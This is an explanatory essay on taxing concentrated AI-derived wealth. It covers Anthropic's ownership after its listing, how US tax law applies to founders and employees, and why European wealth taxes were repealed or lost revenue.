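# Could Concentrated AI-Derived Wealth Actually Be Taxed?

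## Who owns AI wealth, and how is it taxed today?

AI-derived wealth is wealth that people and organisations hold because of artificial intelligence. Most of it is shares in companies that train AI models, make chips or operate data centres, and in older technology firms that own parts of all three. Many proposals for an economy with powerful AI assume that governments can tax this wealth and share the proceeds, perhaps as a basic income or through a public wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund that holds assets for citizens). Whether governments can do this depends first on who owns the wealth and how much tax the owners already pay.

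Fewer than 4,000 billionaires hold a record $15.1 trillion, as Gioino reported in *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide* (2026), and 29 people hold more than a quarter of it. The equivalent share in 2017 was 7%. Technology accounts for the recent growth. Bloomberg figures reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *今年只有科技富豪在赚钱，马斯克独占近四成* (2026) show that about 100 technology billionaires gained $845 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and reached $4.6 trillion, while the other fortunes among the world's 500 largest shrank by $62 billion. Elon Musk alone gained $310 billion. Not all of this wealth comes from AI, since Musk also has rocket and car businesses. These fortunes can also shrink quickly. Larry Ellison of Oracle lost $196 billion in the year after September 2025.

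### From chips to shareholders

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, is a good example because it had to publish a lot about its ownership when it filed for a stock market listing on October 26, 2026. Its shares began trading on November 19.

AI wealth starts with compute, the chips and data centres on which a company trains and runs its models. Anthropic rents much of its compute. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases in the filing. Anthropic rents from two of its biggest shareholders, and has promised at least $121.3 billion to Google up to 2033 and at least $110 billion to Amazon up to 2036, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic uses this hardware to produce model weights, the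 learned numbers that make up a trained model, and stores them as a file. Customers pay to use the model, and the money left after costs is profit. The prospect of future profit gives the company a market value, which is divided among its shares. People, funds and other companies own the shares, and those funds and companies have owners of their own.

A government could tax the chips, the weights, the profit, the shares, or the final owner's income or total wealth. Whichever it taxes is called the tax base.

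Much of the value along the chain is the same value, though. Imagine a laboratory whose only asset is a model with future profits worth $100 today. The weights, the company, all its shares taken together, and a fund that owns all those shares are each worth $100. Adding them up gives $400, but there is only $100 to tax. The values of real companies overlap in the same way. Lichtenberg valued Amazon's stake in Anthropic at about $161 billion and Google's at about $147 billion, based on Anthropic's offer price of $83 a share. Those stakes are part of Anthropic's market value, and they also help support the share prices of Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet. Alphabet has already reported a $117 billion unrealised gain on its private stake, meaning a rise in the value of an asset it has not yet sold. A government that taxed the market value of all three companies would tax roughly $308 billion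 of Anthropic's value twice.

Chips are slightly different because Google owns the hardware it rents to Anthropic, and Anthropic deducts the rent when calculating its profit. The value of Google's data centres can therefore be added to the value of Anthropic's shares without double counting, but not to the value of Google's own shares, which already includes it.

It can be reasonable to tax the same value at two points, and the United States does so on purpose. A company pays 21% federal tax on its profit, and a rich shareholder then pays up to 23.8% on the dividend. Out of $100 of profit, the company pays $21 and the shareholder pays $18.80 of the remaining $79. The total is $39.80, less than the $44.80 one gets by adding the rates, because the first tax shrinks the base of the second. A plan to tax compute, profits and shares will therefore raise less than projected if the revenue from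 each tax is estimated as if the other two did not exist.

### What a 2% wealth tax takes

Wealth is a stock, an amount that exists on a given date. Profit, wages and capital gains are flows, amounts that arrive over a period. An income tax applies to flows. A net wealth tax is a recurring tax, usually annual, on a person's assets minus debts. A capital levy is a one-time tax on wealth.

A 2% wealth tax is heavier than it tends to sound to people used to income tax rates, because it applies to the whole fortune each year and not just to the return. Someone with $100 million who earns 5% on it, or $5 million a year, owes $2 million, which is 40% of the return. Someone who earns 20% on the same fortune, or $20 million, also owes $2 million, which is 10% of the return. A 40% income tax would take $2 million from the first person and $8 million from the second. After twenty years of a 2% annual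 tax, a holding is about a third smaller than it would otherwise have been, which is roughly the effect of a one-off 33% levy.

Economists divide an investment's return into the normal return, which is just enough to make the investment worth making, and economic rent, which is anything above that. A tax on pure rent should leave the investment in place, because the investor would have gone ahead for less, whereas a tax on the normal return may stop it. By this standard, a wealth tax looks badly aimed at AI fortunes, because it takes a larger fraction of an ordinary return than of a very high one. Anthropic's private investors paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share in May and June 2026, and the public paid $83 in November. A 2% tax on the earlier value would have taken $1.18 out of a gain of $24.10, or about 5%.

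Not all of that gain is rent, however. Investors in a young company accept a large chance of losing everything, so they need high returns from the successes to make up for the failures. When the venture firm Bessemer invested in Anthropic, its own staff warned in an April 2024 memo that it could lose some or all of the money (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). Even after an investment succeeds, nobody can say exactly how much of the return was luck, payment for risk, or rent.

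The incidence of a tax falls on whoever ends up poorer because of it, regardless of who sends the payment. A token tax is a tax on the units of text or other output that AI models process or produce. The AI company would send the money, but it could raise its prices, and its business customers could then raise theirs. Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, an article for the Tax Policy Center, that the cost of a token tax can spread across the economy where AI is an input to other goods. A founder who owes tax on shares has far fewer people to pass it on to.

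The last term is elasticity, the percentage change in a tax base for a one percent change in the share its owner keeps after tax. Suppose a tax on some kind of income rises from 20% to 28%. The owner now keeps 72 cents of each dollar instead of 80, which is 10% less. If reported income then falls by 5%, the elasticity is 0.5.

The elasticity of declared wealth depends on whether we measure what owners keep as a share of their wealth or of their return on it. Suppose a new 2% wealth tax makes declared wealth fall by 20%. Owners keep 98% of their wealth, a change of 2%, so the elasticity is 10. But if their return is 5%, they keep only 60% of that return, a change of 40%, so the elasticity is 0.5. Both figures are correct, but comparing the first with an income-tax elasticity of 0.5 would wrongly suggest that wealth is twenty times as responsive to tax as income, because the income-tax figure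 is based on the share of income kept.

### Who holds the shares

Anthropic's seven founders together own only about a tenth of the company, though public discussion of AI wealth is mostly about founders. Each holds about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*), worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The table compares the main holdings using a fully diluted count, which treats options and convertible notes as if their holders had already turned them into shares. Dina gives a fully diluted value of $1.6 trillion at a closing price of $88.91, which implies about 18 billion shares.

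| Holder | Shares (billions) | Value at $83 | Rough share of company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, with all its notes converted | 3.48 | $289 billion | 19% |
| Employees' options and other share awards | 2.9 | $235 billion | 16% |
| Google | 1.77 | $147 billion | 10% |
| Seven founders | 1.69 | $140 billion | 9% |
| Buyers in the public offering | 1.13 | $94 billion | 6% |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 0.85 | $70 billion | 5% |
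| Menlo Ventures | 0.3 | $25 billion | 2% |
| Lightspeed Venture Partners | 0.3 | $25 billion | 2% |
| Bessemer Venture Partners | 0.12 | $10 billion | 1% |

Most of the remaining 30% presumably belongs to investors from earlier funding rounds and to staff who already own shares outright. A billionaire tax that applied only to the seven founders would cover less than a tenth of Anthropic's value.

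Anthropic's employees together hold more than its founders do. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, counted about 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91, plus 1.1 billion other share awards, in a company of around 5,300 people. Outside estimates that Cameron cites put up to 2,800 employees above $10 million and 600 above $100 million. Most of these people are very wealthy but far from being billionaires, so the threshold of a wealth tax greatly affects how much of their wealth it reaches.

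Large technology companies also own stakes in the AI laboratories. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) complained that people talk constantly about both groups of companies but hardly ever mention that one is buying up the other. Siegler sees the stakes as hedges, because Google or Amazon still profits if a laboratory beats its own models. For tax purposes, this means a good part of AI wealth is inside companies whose shares are spread among index funds, pension savers and a few older billionaires.

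Venture funds add another layer of ownership because they invest mainly on behalf of others. Menlo's Matt Murphy said the job is to "get dollars back into foundations and endowments". These layers can also hide how much an individual owns. Sound Ventures, actor Ashton Kutcher's fund, turned $435 million of Anthropic stock into about $7 billion, but Cameron notes that Kutcher's own share of the fund is not public.

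OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has an even larger charitable owner. After the company restructured in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of it and Microsoft about 27%. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) repeats these figures, but later funding rounds may have diluted both stakes. The foundation's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). That makes it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report excerpted by Slashdot (*OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*, 2026). The foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025.

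Foreigners own some American AI shares. Singapore's state fund GIC co-led Anthropic's funding round of February 2026, and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought shares alongside the public offering. But for most governments, the problem is that nearly all the owners live in another country. Americans took 94% of the year's net gains among the 500 richest people in the Bloomberg data. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an automated economy in which foreigners own a fraction of each country's capital and a fraction of its AI. The income from those fractions leaves the country before any domestic household receives it. A country behind the technological frontier therefore can't reach that income by taxing its own rich, however high the rate.

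In the United States, share ownership is much more unequal than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite estimates of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded stock, with ownership of technology start-ups even more concentrated. If AI shifts income from wages to capital, that income will move from the most evenly distributed source to the least.

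### What US law charges a founder

The federal income tax applies to a gain when the owner sells. A founder who paid almost nothing for shares in 2021 and now holds $20 billion of them has no taxable income from that rise. *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders together took nearly $2 billion from the listing, by selling a small part of their shares. At the top federal rate of 23.8% on long-held shares, the federal tax on that sale is at most about $450 million, or a third of one percent of what the seven own. California, which taxes gains like any other income at up to 13.3%, could add some $250 million. A 2% federal wealth tax would have come to $2.8 billion, more than the founders received from the sale.

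Federal law taxes most share awards to employees, and the profit on most of their options, as wages, at rates of up to 37%. The tax is due when the employee receives the shares. An early engineer at Anthropic may well pay a higher rate, and pay it sooner, than a founder with a hundred times as much wealth.

A founder who wants to spend money without selling listed shares can borrow against them. The loan is not income, so it isn't taxed, and the borrower can let the debt grow for as long as the shares grow faster. Critics call the full strategy "buy, borrow, die". It has become the standard explanation of how the very rich avoid income tax, but the evidence for the borrowing step is weaker than its fame suggests. Edward Fox and Zachary Liscow found in *The Role of Unrealized Gains and Borrowing in the Taxation of the Rich* that new borrowing by the wealthiest 1% of Americans came to only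 1–2% of their economic income each year, which was small compared with their new unrealised gains. Mostly the rich have plenty of cash and don't sell their shares. A tax on loans against shares would therefore miss most of the untaxed gain.

When an owner dies, the law resets the purchase price of the shares to their value on that day (tax lawyers call this "step-up in basis"), so no one pays income tax on the gain made during the owner's life. If a founder bought a share for one cent and it is worth $83 at death, the heirs can sell it for $83 and owe no income tax. The separate estate tax takes 40% of an estate's value above $15 million, but bequests to a spouse or to charity are exempt, and careful use of trusts can greatly reduce the tax. The heirs of Samsung's Lee Kun-hee, who died in 2020, have paid South Korea more than $8 billion, which shows that a large inheritance tax on a technology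 fortune is possible. Timing is the harder problem with AI founders. As the UBS economist James Mazeau has observed, many of the very richest people are young technology entrepreneurs, and a tax collected at death may not come due for fifty years.

Section 1202 of the tax code also gives relief for small-business stock. An individual who has held shares in a small company for five years can sell them with no federal tax on gains of up to $10 million, or up to ten times the purchase price if that is more. (For shares issued since July 2025, Congress has raised the $10 million to $15 million and allowed partial relief after three years.) The company must have had no more than $50 million in assets when it issued the shares, now $75 million, and a frontier laboratory passes that limit with its first big funding round. For a founder with $20 billion, the basic $10 million allowance covers a twentieth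 of one percent of the fortune. But a founder who gives early shares to relatives or to certain trusts gives each of them a separate $10 million allowance. The ten-times rule can also be worth a lot to early backers. Somebody who put in $5 million at the start can take out $50 million of gain free of federal tax.

The result is a light tax on income from capital, which Gordon and Patel think matters far more than whether Congress passes a special tax on AI. They draw on a working paper by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, who modelled how AI might affect the federal debt. The official projection is that debt will rise from 101% of national income today to 175% by 2056. In the most favourable AI scenario, workers lose their jobs to AI, the savings go to the owners of capital, and debt still reaches about 126%. If the government taxed those gains at ordinary income rates, debt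 would fall below today's level.

### The pledge, and the owners who pay nothing

Gifts to charity are the other way out of the tax system, and at Anthropic they could be very large. Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). At the offer price, those pledges are worth about $112 billion in total and would leave each founder with about $4 billion. About half of the employees also pledge shares through a programme in which the company matches their pledges. The company has added a fund of its own, starting with 5% of its shares (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Anthropic puts the total at roughly 20% of the company, in a passage quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026).

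A founder who sells $100 of shares pays up to $23.80 in federal tax, but if the founder gives the shares to a charity instead, neither of them pays tax on the gain, even when the charity sells. The founder may also deduct the shares' full market value from taxable income, but the deduction for such gifts cannot exceed 30% of a year's income, and founders have little income compared with their wealth. If the founders took about $270 million each from the listing and had no other income, each could deduct about $80 million for the year, against a pledge worth $16 billion. The tax avoided on the gain is a much larger saving, since selling $112 billion of founders' shares would produce around $27 billion in federal tax.

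Supporters of the pledge can argue that the public gains more from $112 billion for charity than from $27 billion for the Treasury, particularly since the founders might otherwise have held the shares until death and paid no income tax on the gain. Critics can reply that donors choose the causes and the timing without any say from voters. The founders own the pledged shares until they transfer them, so a wealth tax would normally count them. Dario Amodei has already transferred 4.6 million shares, worth about $380 million at the offer price, to donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants later. He no longer owns those shares but still votes them.

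Founders usually have a strong reason to keep their shares because the shares carry votes, but Anthropic has removed that reason. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote but no right to dividends or any other money. The share belongs to a company of the seven founders, who could give away almost everything else, or sell it to pay a tax, and keep that vote. The common objection that a wealth tax would force founders to surrender control of their companies is therefore weak here.

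Anthropic's new fund is unusual because it is a wholly owned subsidiary without charitable status. Anthropic chose this structure so that it could switch between forms of giving, including direct payments to particular groups of people. Because Anthropic owns the fund, the fund's $70 billion of shares stay within the company for now, and whether they ever count as anyone's taxable wealth depends on what the board does with them.

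Many shareholders besides charities owe little or no US tax on their investments. Pension accounts pay nothing while the money stays inside them. Foreigners generally owe US tax only on dividends, which young technology companies rarely pay, and not on gains from selling American shares. Foreign state funds are largely exempt even from the dividend tax. University endowments pay little, although since 2026 the richest have owed up to 8% of their investment income. *The Dwindling Taxable Share of U.S. Corporate Stock* (Rosenthal and Austin, 2016) estimated that taxable accounts held only about 24% of US corporate stock in 2015, down from more than 80% in 1965. That estimate is old and covers all American companies. Anthropic's taxable share is probably larger today because of the stock its founders and employees hold, but it will fall as they donate shares and sell others to pension funds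 and foreigners. Only a tax collected before shareholders receive anything, such as the 21% tax on the company's profit, reaches the exempt owners.

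## Why did most countries repeal their wealth taxes?

A net wealth tax would apply to a founder's unsold shares, which the US income tax does not. Twelve rich countries, all in Europe, had such a tax in 1990, but only four still had one in 2017 (OECD, 2018).

Austria repealed its wealth tax in 1994. Denmark and Germany followed in 1997, the Netherlands in 2001, Finland, Iceland and Luxembourg in 2006, and Sweden in 2007. Spain kept its law but gave every taxpayer a 100% credit from 2008. After the financial crisis, Iceland taxed wealth again from 2010 to 2014 as an emergency measure. Spain withdrew its credit in 2011, supposedly for a short time, and has taxed wealth ever since. France, one of four countries still taxing wealth in 2017, replaced its tax with one on real estate alone in January 2018.

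According to the OECD, governments gave three main reasons for repealing their wealth taxes. First, the taxes distorted economic decisions and risked driving capital abroad, especially once money could move freely to tax havens. Second, they did little to redistribute wealth, because exemptions, avoidance and evasion left much of it untaxed. Third, they cost a lot to run for the little revenue they raised. The low revenue also made repeal easier, since governments had little to replace.

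Other taxes on the rich also fell in these years. The average top income tax rate in OECD countries dropped from 65.7% in 1981 to 41.4% in 2008, and the average corporate tax rate dropped from 47% in 1981 to 24% in 2017. Some of the repeals may therefore have had more to do with the politics of the time than with problems specific to taxing wealth.

### Revenue stayed flat while wealth grew

In 2016, wealth taxes on individuals raised between 0.2% of GDP in Spain and 1.0% in Switzerland. Revenue also failed to keep up with household wealth, which rose by almost 80% relative to national income across eight large rich economies between 1970 and 2010. At an unchanged rate, a tax that collected 0.3% of national income in 1970 should have collected about 0.54% in 2010. Instead, revenue as a share of the economy was roughly stable in Austria, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden, and it fell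 in Denmark, Finland and Germany. The OECD attributes this to changes in the design of the taxes, outdated property values, and avoidance and evasion.

To estimate how much revenue existing wealth taxes failed to raise, Saez and Zucman (2022), in *Wealth Taxation*, calculated what a 1% tax on the richest 1% of adults would raise if it applied only to wealth above the threshold for entering that group. In Western Europe, the group owns about a quarter of all household wealth, and about two-thirds of that lies above the threshold. Household wealth is about six times GDP, so the tax would raise 1% × 25% × 2/3 × 600%, or about 1% of GDP. The table compares their estimate for each country with what its actual tax raised in 2016.

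| Country | Households liable | Actual revenue (% of GDP) | 1% tax on the top 1% (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 0.5% | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| France | 1% | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Norway | 13% | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Switzerland | 25% | 1.03 | 1.36 |

The estimates in the last column assume that every asset is valued at its market price and that nobody hides or moves anything, so no real tax would raise quite that much. Still, France charged up to 1.5% on about the same group of people and collected only roughly a quarter of the estimate.

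### Which countries tax wealth in 2026

In April, the IEA (2026), a free-market think tank in London, counted only Spain, Norway and Switzerland as OECD members with a wealth tax. It left out Colombia, which joined the OECD in 2020 and also taxes wealth. Hungary's parliament then passed a wealth tax on November 24, 2026, and the president signed it six days later. *The Wealth Tax Is in the Annex* (Tedds, 2026) reports that the Hungarian government expects to raise HUF 200 billion a year, a little over half a billion euros, from about 15,000 people. Five OECD members now have a general wealth tax in law.

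Spain has also added to its tax. Its regions set their own reliefs, and Madrid used this power to exempt its residents completely. The national government responded with a second tax on large fortunes, which has raised more than €600 million, according to the World Inequality Database's *Spanish Tax on Large Fortunes raises over €600 million in revenue*. It could do this because it has authority over the regions, whereas no authority above France or Sweden could do the same when their neighbours offered rich people a lower tax.

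### Germany used property values from 1964

Germany taxed individuals' wealth at a single rate of 1%. It valued shares, bonds and bank deposits at their current value, but land and buildings at official values from 1964, or from 1935 in the former East Germany, with a fixed uplift.

Suppose two West German families each owned DM 1 million in 1995, one in bonds and the other in a house that officials had valued at DM 150,000 in 1964. The law set a house's taxable value at 140% of its 1964 value, which made this one DM 210,000. Before allowances, the family with the bonds owed DM 10,000 a year in wealth tax and the family with the house owed DM 2,100.

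In June 1995 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that this broke the constitution's guarantee of equal treatment. The court did not forbid wealth taxes. It gave parliament until the end of 1996 to write new rules and let the government collect under the old ones until then. The Green party proposed a bill that would have revalued all property at 1996 prices and raised the personal allowance to DM 350,000 (Scheel, Eichstädt-Bohlig et al., *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuregelung der Vermögensteuer und der Erbschaftsteuer*, 1996). The Greens expected their changes to raise an extra DM 5 billion from the wealth tax. The governing parties proposed a rival bill to drop the tax, and the deadline passed without a reform. Parliament never formally repealed the law, but it has not been applied since 1997, according to the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen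 Bundestages, *Wiederbelebung der Vermögensteuer durch geplante Grundsteuerreform?*, 2019).

Germany could have fixed the outdated property values used for its wealth tax, but the governing parties did not want to keep the tax. In 2018 the court that had ruled against the wealth tax struck down the ordinary property tax for relying on the same outdated values. This time the government proposed new valuation rules, because towns depended on the money.

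One part of the 1995 decision did concern the idea of a wealth tax itself. The court wrote that the tax must be payable out of the normal expected return on wealth, and that all taxes together should take only about half of that return. Germany's top income tax rate was 53% at the time, so a strict reading left no room for a wealth tax on the richest. But the half-share rule was a side remark that did not decide the case, and in 2006 the court declined to derive any general ceiling on taxation from the constitution. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Verfassungsgerichtliche Vorgaben für die Vermögensbesteuerung* (2013) concludes that the court has probably abandoned the half-share rule.

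Shares in a listed AI company have a market price every trading day, so officials would have no reason to use old values. But the German problem would return in another form if the tax counted listed shares at full value and private companies or property at a discount.

### Sweden and France exempted the biggest owners

Critics of Sweden's wealth tax complained that it fell on the wrong people. It covered the houses and savings of the middle class, while special rules for business assets exempted large, closely held companies, where the richest families had their money. *Taxing Our Wealth* (Scheuer and Slemrod, 2020) reports that this made the tax regressive, with the richest paying a smaller share of their wealth than people who had much less. Critics also blamed the tax for avoidance, evasion and the flight of capital to tax havens.

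Parliament could have removed the exemption, but that would have made owners more likely to leave. A country that taxes people only while they live there has to worry about such departures, and the threat of them was a major argument for repeal in Sweden. The underlying weakness was taxing mobile people by residence, more than the design of the exemption. A Swedish government could have reduced that weakness only by continuing to tax people for some years after they left.

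The numbers are clearer for France because a study by Laurent Bach and colleagues, summarised by Saez and Zucman, matched tax returns to business ownership. The French tax applied to households with more than €1.3 million, about 351,000 of them in 2016, but exempted shares held by people who ran the companies they owned. For the 370 richest households, this exemption cut the taxable amount to a tenth of what it would have been and the effective rate from 1.5% to about 0.15%. Saez and Zucman compare the French tax to an American wealth tax that leaves out Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

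Taxing those shares would not have solved the problem, because France also capped income tax and wealth tax together at 75% of taxable income. Suppose somebody with €1 billion owes €15 million in wealth tax but reports an income of only €2 million, having left the rest of the year's profit in a holding company. The cap limits the two taxes to a total of €1.5 million. If income tax takes €900,000 of that, €600,000 is left for the wealth tax, or 0.06% of the fortune. Bach and colleagues found that even with owner-managers' shares in the base, the effective rate at the top would have been only about 0.3%. Such a cap protects founders who have billions in unsold shares and a modest salary.

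In 2018, Emmanuel Macron's government exempted shares and other financial assets from the wealth tax instead of trying to close these gaps, and kept the tax on real estate above €1.3 million. The finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, presented the change as part of a package to "attract more foreign investment" (quoted in Bunn, *What the US Can Learn from the Adoption (and Repeal)*). The tax's share of French government revenue fell from a peak of 0.55% in 2014 to 0.19% in 2020.

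Le Maire argued against the idea itself, because shares and their owners can move, unlike buildings. The French tax is a poor test of that argument for the very largest fortunes, since their owners paid about 0.15%. It is a better test for people somewhat less rich, such as heirs with a portfolio of listed shares, who often paid the full rate. Founders lost the exemption when they sold their companies, so they had a good reason to leave the country before selling.

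France's present tax would cover almost no AI wealth. A founder would owe tax on a house in Paris but not on $20 billion of shares.

### Why Switzerland kept its tax

Switzerland's wealth tax is older than its modern income tax. There is no federal wealth tax, but each of the 26 cantons, the Swiss equivalent of states, must levy one and chooses its own rates. Each municipality then multiplies the cantonal bill by its own factor. Scheuer and Slemrod found that the combined top rate in 2018 ranged from 0.1% in Nidwalden to 1.1% in Geneva, and was below 0.5% in 16 of the 26 cantonal capitals.

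The thresholds are low. A married couple in Jura began paying at about $55,000 of wealth, and one in Schwyz at $250,000. The tax covers nearly everything a resident owns worldwide except pensions, household goods and foreign real estate, and owners may deduct their debts. Annual wealth declarations also help officials enforce the income tax, because they can check whether a person's wealth has grown faster than their declared income could explain.

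Wealthy Swiss residents accept this because they are spared other taxes. An ordinary investor pays no tax on gains from selling shares, and almost all cantons have abolished inheritance tax between parents and children. *One of the world's richest countries has taxed personal wealth* (Ma, 2026) puts the effective wealth tax on $1 billion in Zurich at 0.7%, or $7 million a year. An American founder who sold $1 billion of shares bought for almost nothing would owe up to $238 million in federal tax, equal to 34 years of wealth tax in Zurich, but one who never sold would owe nothing. The Swiss system therefore taxes founders less if they sell and more if they hold their shares, as most AI founders are doing.

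Norway fits the same pattern. It has no inheritance tax, and its wealth tax starts at a fairly low level of wealth. The OECD concluded from such cases that a country has little reason to add a wealth tax if it already taxes capital income broadly and inheritances well, but more reason if it doesn't. The United States is in between, since it taxes capital gains but not those on assets held until death.

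Swiss voters have repeatedly chosen in referendums to keep the tax, and the country still has many rich residents. Ma reports that the number of Swiss adults with between $5 million and $10 million grew by 7.4% a year from 2000 to 2025. Part of that growth is due to the exchange rate, because the franc roughly doubled against the dollar in those years, and nobody knows how many more there would have been without the tax.

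But Switzerland is a discouraging model for anyone who wants to tax a few AI billionaires. Saez and Zucman estimate that a 1% tax on the top 1% would raise 1.36% of Swiss GDP, so a more typical Swiss rate of 0.5% would raise about 0.7%. The actual tax raises 1.03%, so about a third of the revenue must come from wealth below the top 1%, much of it middle-class. Despite the tax, wealth in Switzerland is highly concentrated by international standards. Valuations may also be lenient, because cantonal officials have a lot of discretion in valuing private companies.

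### Did the economics fail, or the politics?

Two writers at the libertarian Cato Institute think wealth taxes failed for economic reasons. Edwards (2026), in *Failures of Wealth Taxation*, cites low revenue, complexity, capital flight and slower growth. Michel (2026), in *Even Where They Still Exist, Wealth Taxes Are Costly*, sees the same problems in Colombia, Norway and Spain. Their best evidence is that nine of the twelve governments that had wealth taxes repealed them, and it would be odd if all nine had misjudged their own tax.

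Saez and Zucman, who advised Senator Elizabeth Warren on her 2019 wealth tax proposal, say wealth taxes failed for reasons that were "political, not economic". In their account, thresholds were low enough to tax homeowners with little cash, who demanded relief. Business owners asked for relief on the same grounds and benefited much more from it. Governments also let people escape the tax by moving, and relied on taxpayers to declare their own wealth when banks could have reported it.

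The political account has decent support. The Economics Observatory, a British site where economists explain research, found limited evidence for the economic harms that politicians cited when they announced repeals. Wealth taxes changed what people reported much more than what they saved, and the few studies that detected people leaving concerned moves between regions of one country. In France, the repeal was unpopular because many people saw the tax as a symbol of fairness.

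Even if the exemptions were political choices, governments may not have been able to avoid them. They granted them partly for economic reasons, such as the fear that a family firm would have to sell assets to pay the tax. Even the OECD, which generally wants fewer exemptions, recommends one for business assets if the criteria are strict. If many countries have given in to the same pressure, the next one to adopt a wealth tax probably will too.

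Saez and Zucman propose a very high threshold, so that campaigns for relief can't point to ordinary homeowners or shopkeepers who pay the tax. But in their own example, the US estate tax, opponents won large cuts in the early 2000s by talking about small family farms, even though the threshold already exempted most small businesses. AI founders would attract less sympathy than farmers, but the thousands of Anthropic employees with shares might attract more than the founders.

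The weak evidence of harm from past wealth taxes also gives little support to the case for a tighter one. The studies looked at taxes that were easy to avoid, and an owner who can avoid a tax has no need to cut investment or move abroad. Tax Policy Associates (2025), a British think tank, makes this criticism of recent UK proposals, which allow no exemptions but base their estimates of behaviour on older taxes that had many. The Scottish Government's *Wealth taxation in Scotland* also warns against applying foreign results directly to a country with different taxes on capital.

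The American plans set much higher rates than the European taxes, whose top rates averaged about 1%. Warren's plan reached 6% on wealth above $1 billion, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed 8% above $10 billion, a rate no European country has come close to trying. The combined wealth of the 400 richest Americans grew by 7.3% a year after inflation between 1982 and 2018, so the Sanders rate would have made a typical fortune of that size shrink. A founder facing 8% has far more reason to leave, or to hire good lawyers to reduce the tax, than a Swedish manufacturer had at 1.5%.

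Some of the old problems have become easier to solve. Tax havens began automatically sending bank information to European governments only in 2017 and 2018, when eight of the nine countries had already repealed their wealth taxes. This change matters less for AI founders than for people with cash in secret accounts. Founders' stakes appear in company records and, after a listing, often in public filings, so they would have to rely on legal ways to avoid the tax.

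## How much taxable wealth disappears through avoidance?

A wealth tax can lose part of its base even if no one leaves the country. Owners can save less, move money into exempt assets, understate what their assets are worth, exaggerate their debts, or hide assets.

Of these responses, only lower saving destroys capital. If a family reacts to the tax by spending $5 million it would otherwise have invested, that money no longer finances a business, and an audit can't recover it. If the family instead hides the $5 million in an undeclared account in Panama, the capital still exists, and the government can tax it after finding the account. Holding exempt assets is usually legal, so the government would have to change the law to tax them.

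Valuation discounts can legally remove a lot of wealth from the tax base. In the early 2010s, Norway's wealth tax counted bank deposits in full but a family's home at only 25% of its estimated market value (Ring 2024, *Wealth Taxation and Household Saving*). A Norwegian who moved 10 million kroner from the bank into a home could reduce taxable wealth by 7.5 million kroner and, at a rate of 1%, save 75,000 kroner a year. *Saving Effects of a Real-Life Imperfectly Implemented Net Wealth Tax*, by Alstadsæter, Bjørneby and colleagues, describes such rules as compromises that make the tax easier to assess and easier for owners with little cash to pay.

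### The estimates run from almost nothing to 43%

*Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxation* (Londoño-Vélez and Avila-Mahecha, 2024) reports that published elasticities of declared wealth range from 0.054 to 43.2. These elasticities measure how declared wealth responds to changes in the share of wealth that owners keep after tax, so an elasticity of 43 means that a 1% wealth tax cuts declared wealth by about 43%.

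*Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues, 2022) compared declared wealth from 2003 to 2015 across all 26 Swiss cantons, which changed their tax rates by different amounts. It estimated that cutting the top rate by one percentage point raised declared wealth by 43% after five years. No canton made so large a cut, because the average top rate was only 0.53%. Sixteen of the twenty largest cuts were below 0.2 points. By the same estimate, a cut of 0.1 points would raise declared wealth by about 4%.

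Brülhart and colleagues used individual tax records from two neighbouring cantons to see where the extra wealth came from. In 2009 Lucerne halved its wealth tax, while Bern, after narrowly deciding against a larger reform, cut its own by about 14%. By 2015 declared wealth had grown 33.7 percentage points more in Lucerne than in Bern. People moving between cantons or from abroad accounted for 24% of the difference, and rising house prices for 21%. Extra saving, including the tax that people no longer paid, explained at most 6%. The other 49% came from a rise in the declared financial assets of people who had not moved.

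Brülhart and colleagues think most of that 49% was money people had previously hidden. Swiss banks do not report customers' balances to the tax office, so taxpayers declare their own accounts. In a household survey, income from wealth grew 30 percentage points faster in Lucerne than in Bern, although saving grew only 3.5 points faster. But the researchers estimated the hidden money by subtracting the other explanations from the total, so any error in those estimates also affects this one. Formal confessions of hidden assets made up only about 1.5% of the total response. The researchers argue that large sums are safer to declare a little at a time, which fits the gradual rise in declared wealth. Even so, the standard economic model of evasion predicts that changing the tax rate would not affect cheating when fines are proportional to the unpaid tax, as they are in Switzerland.

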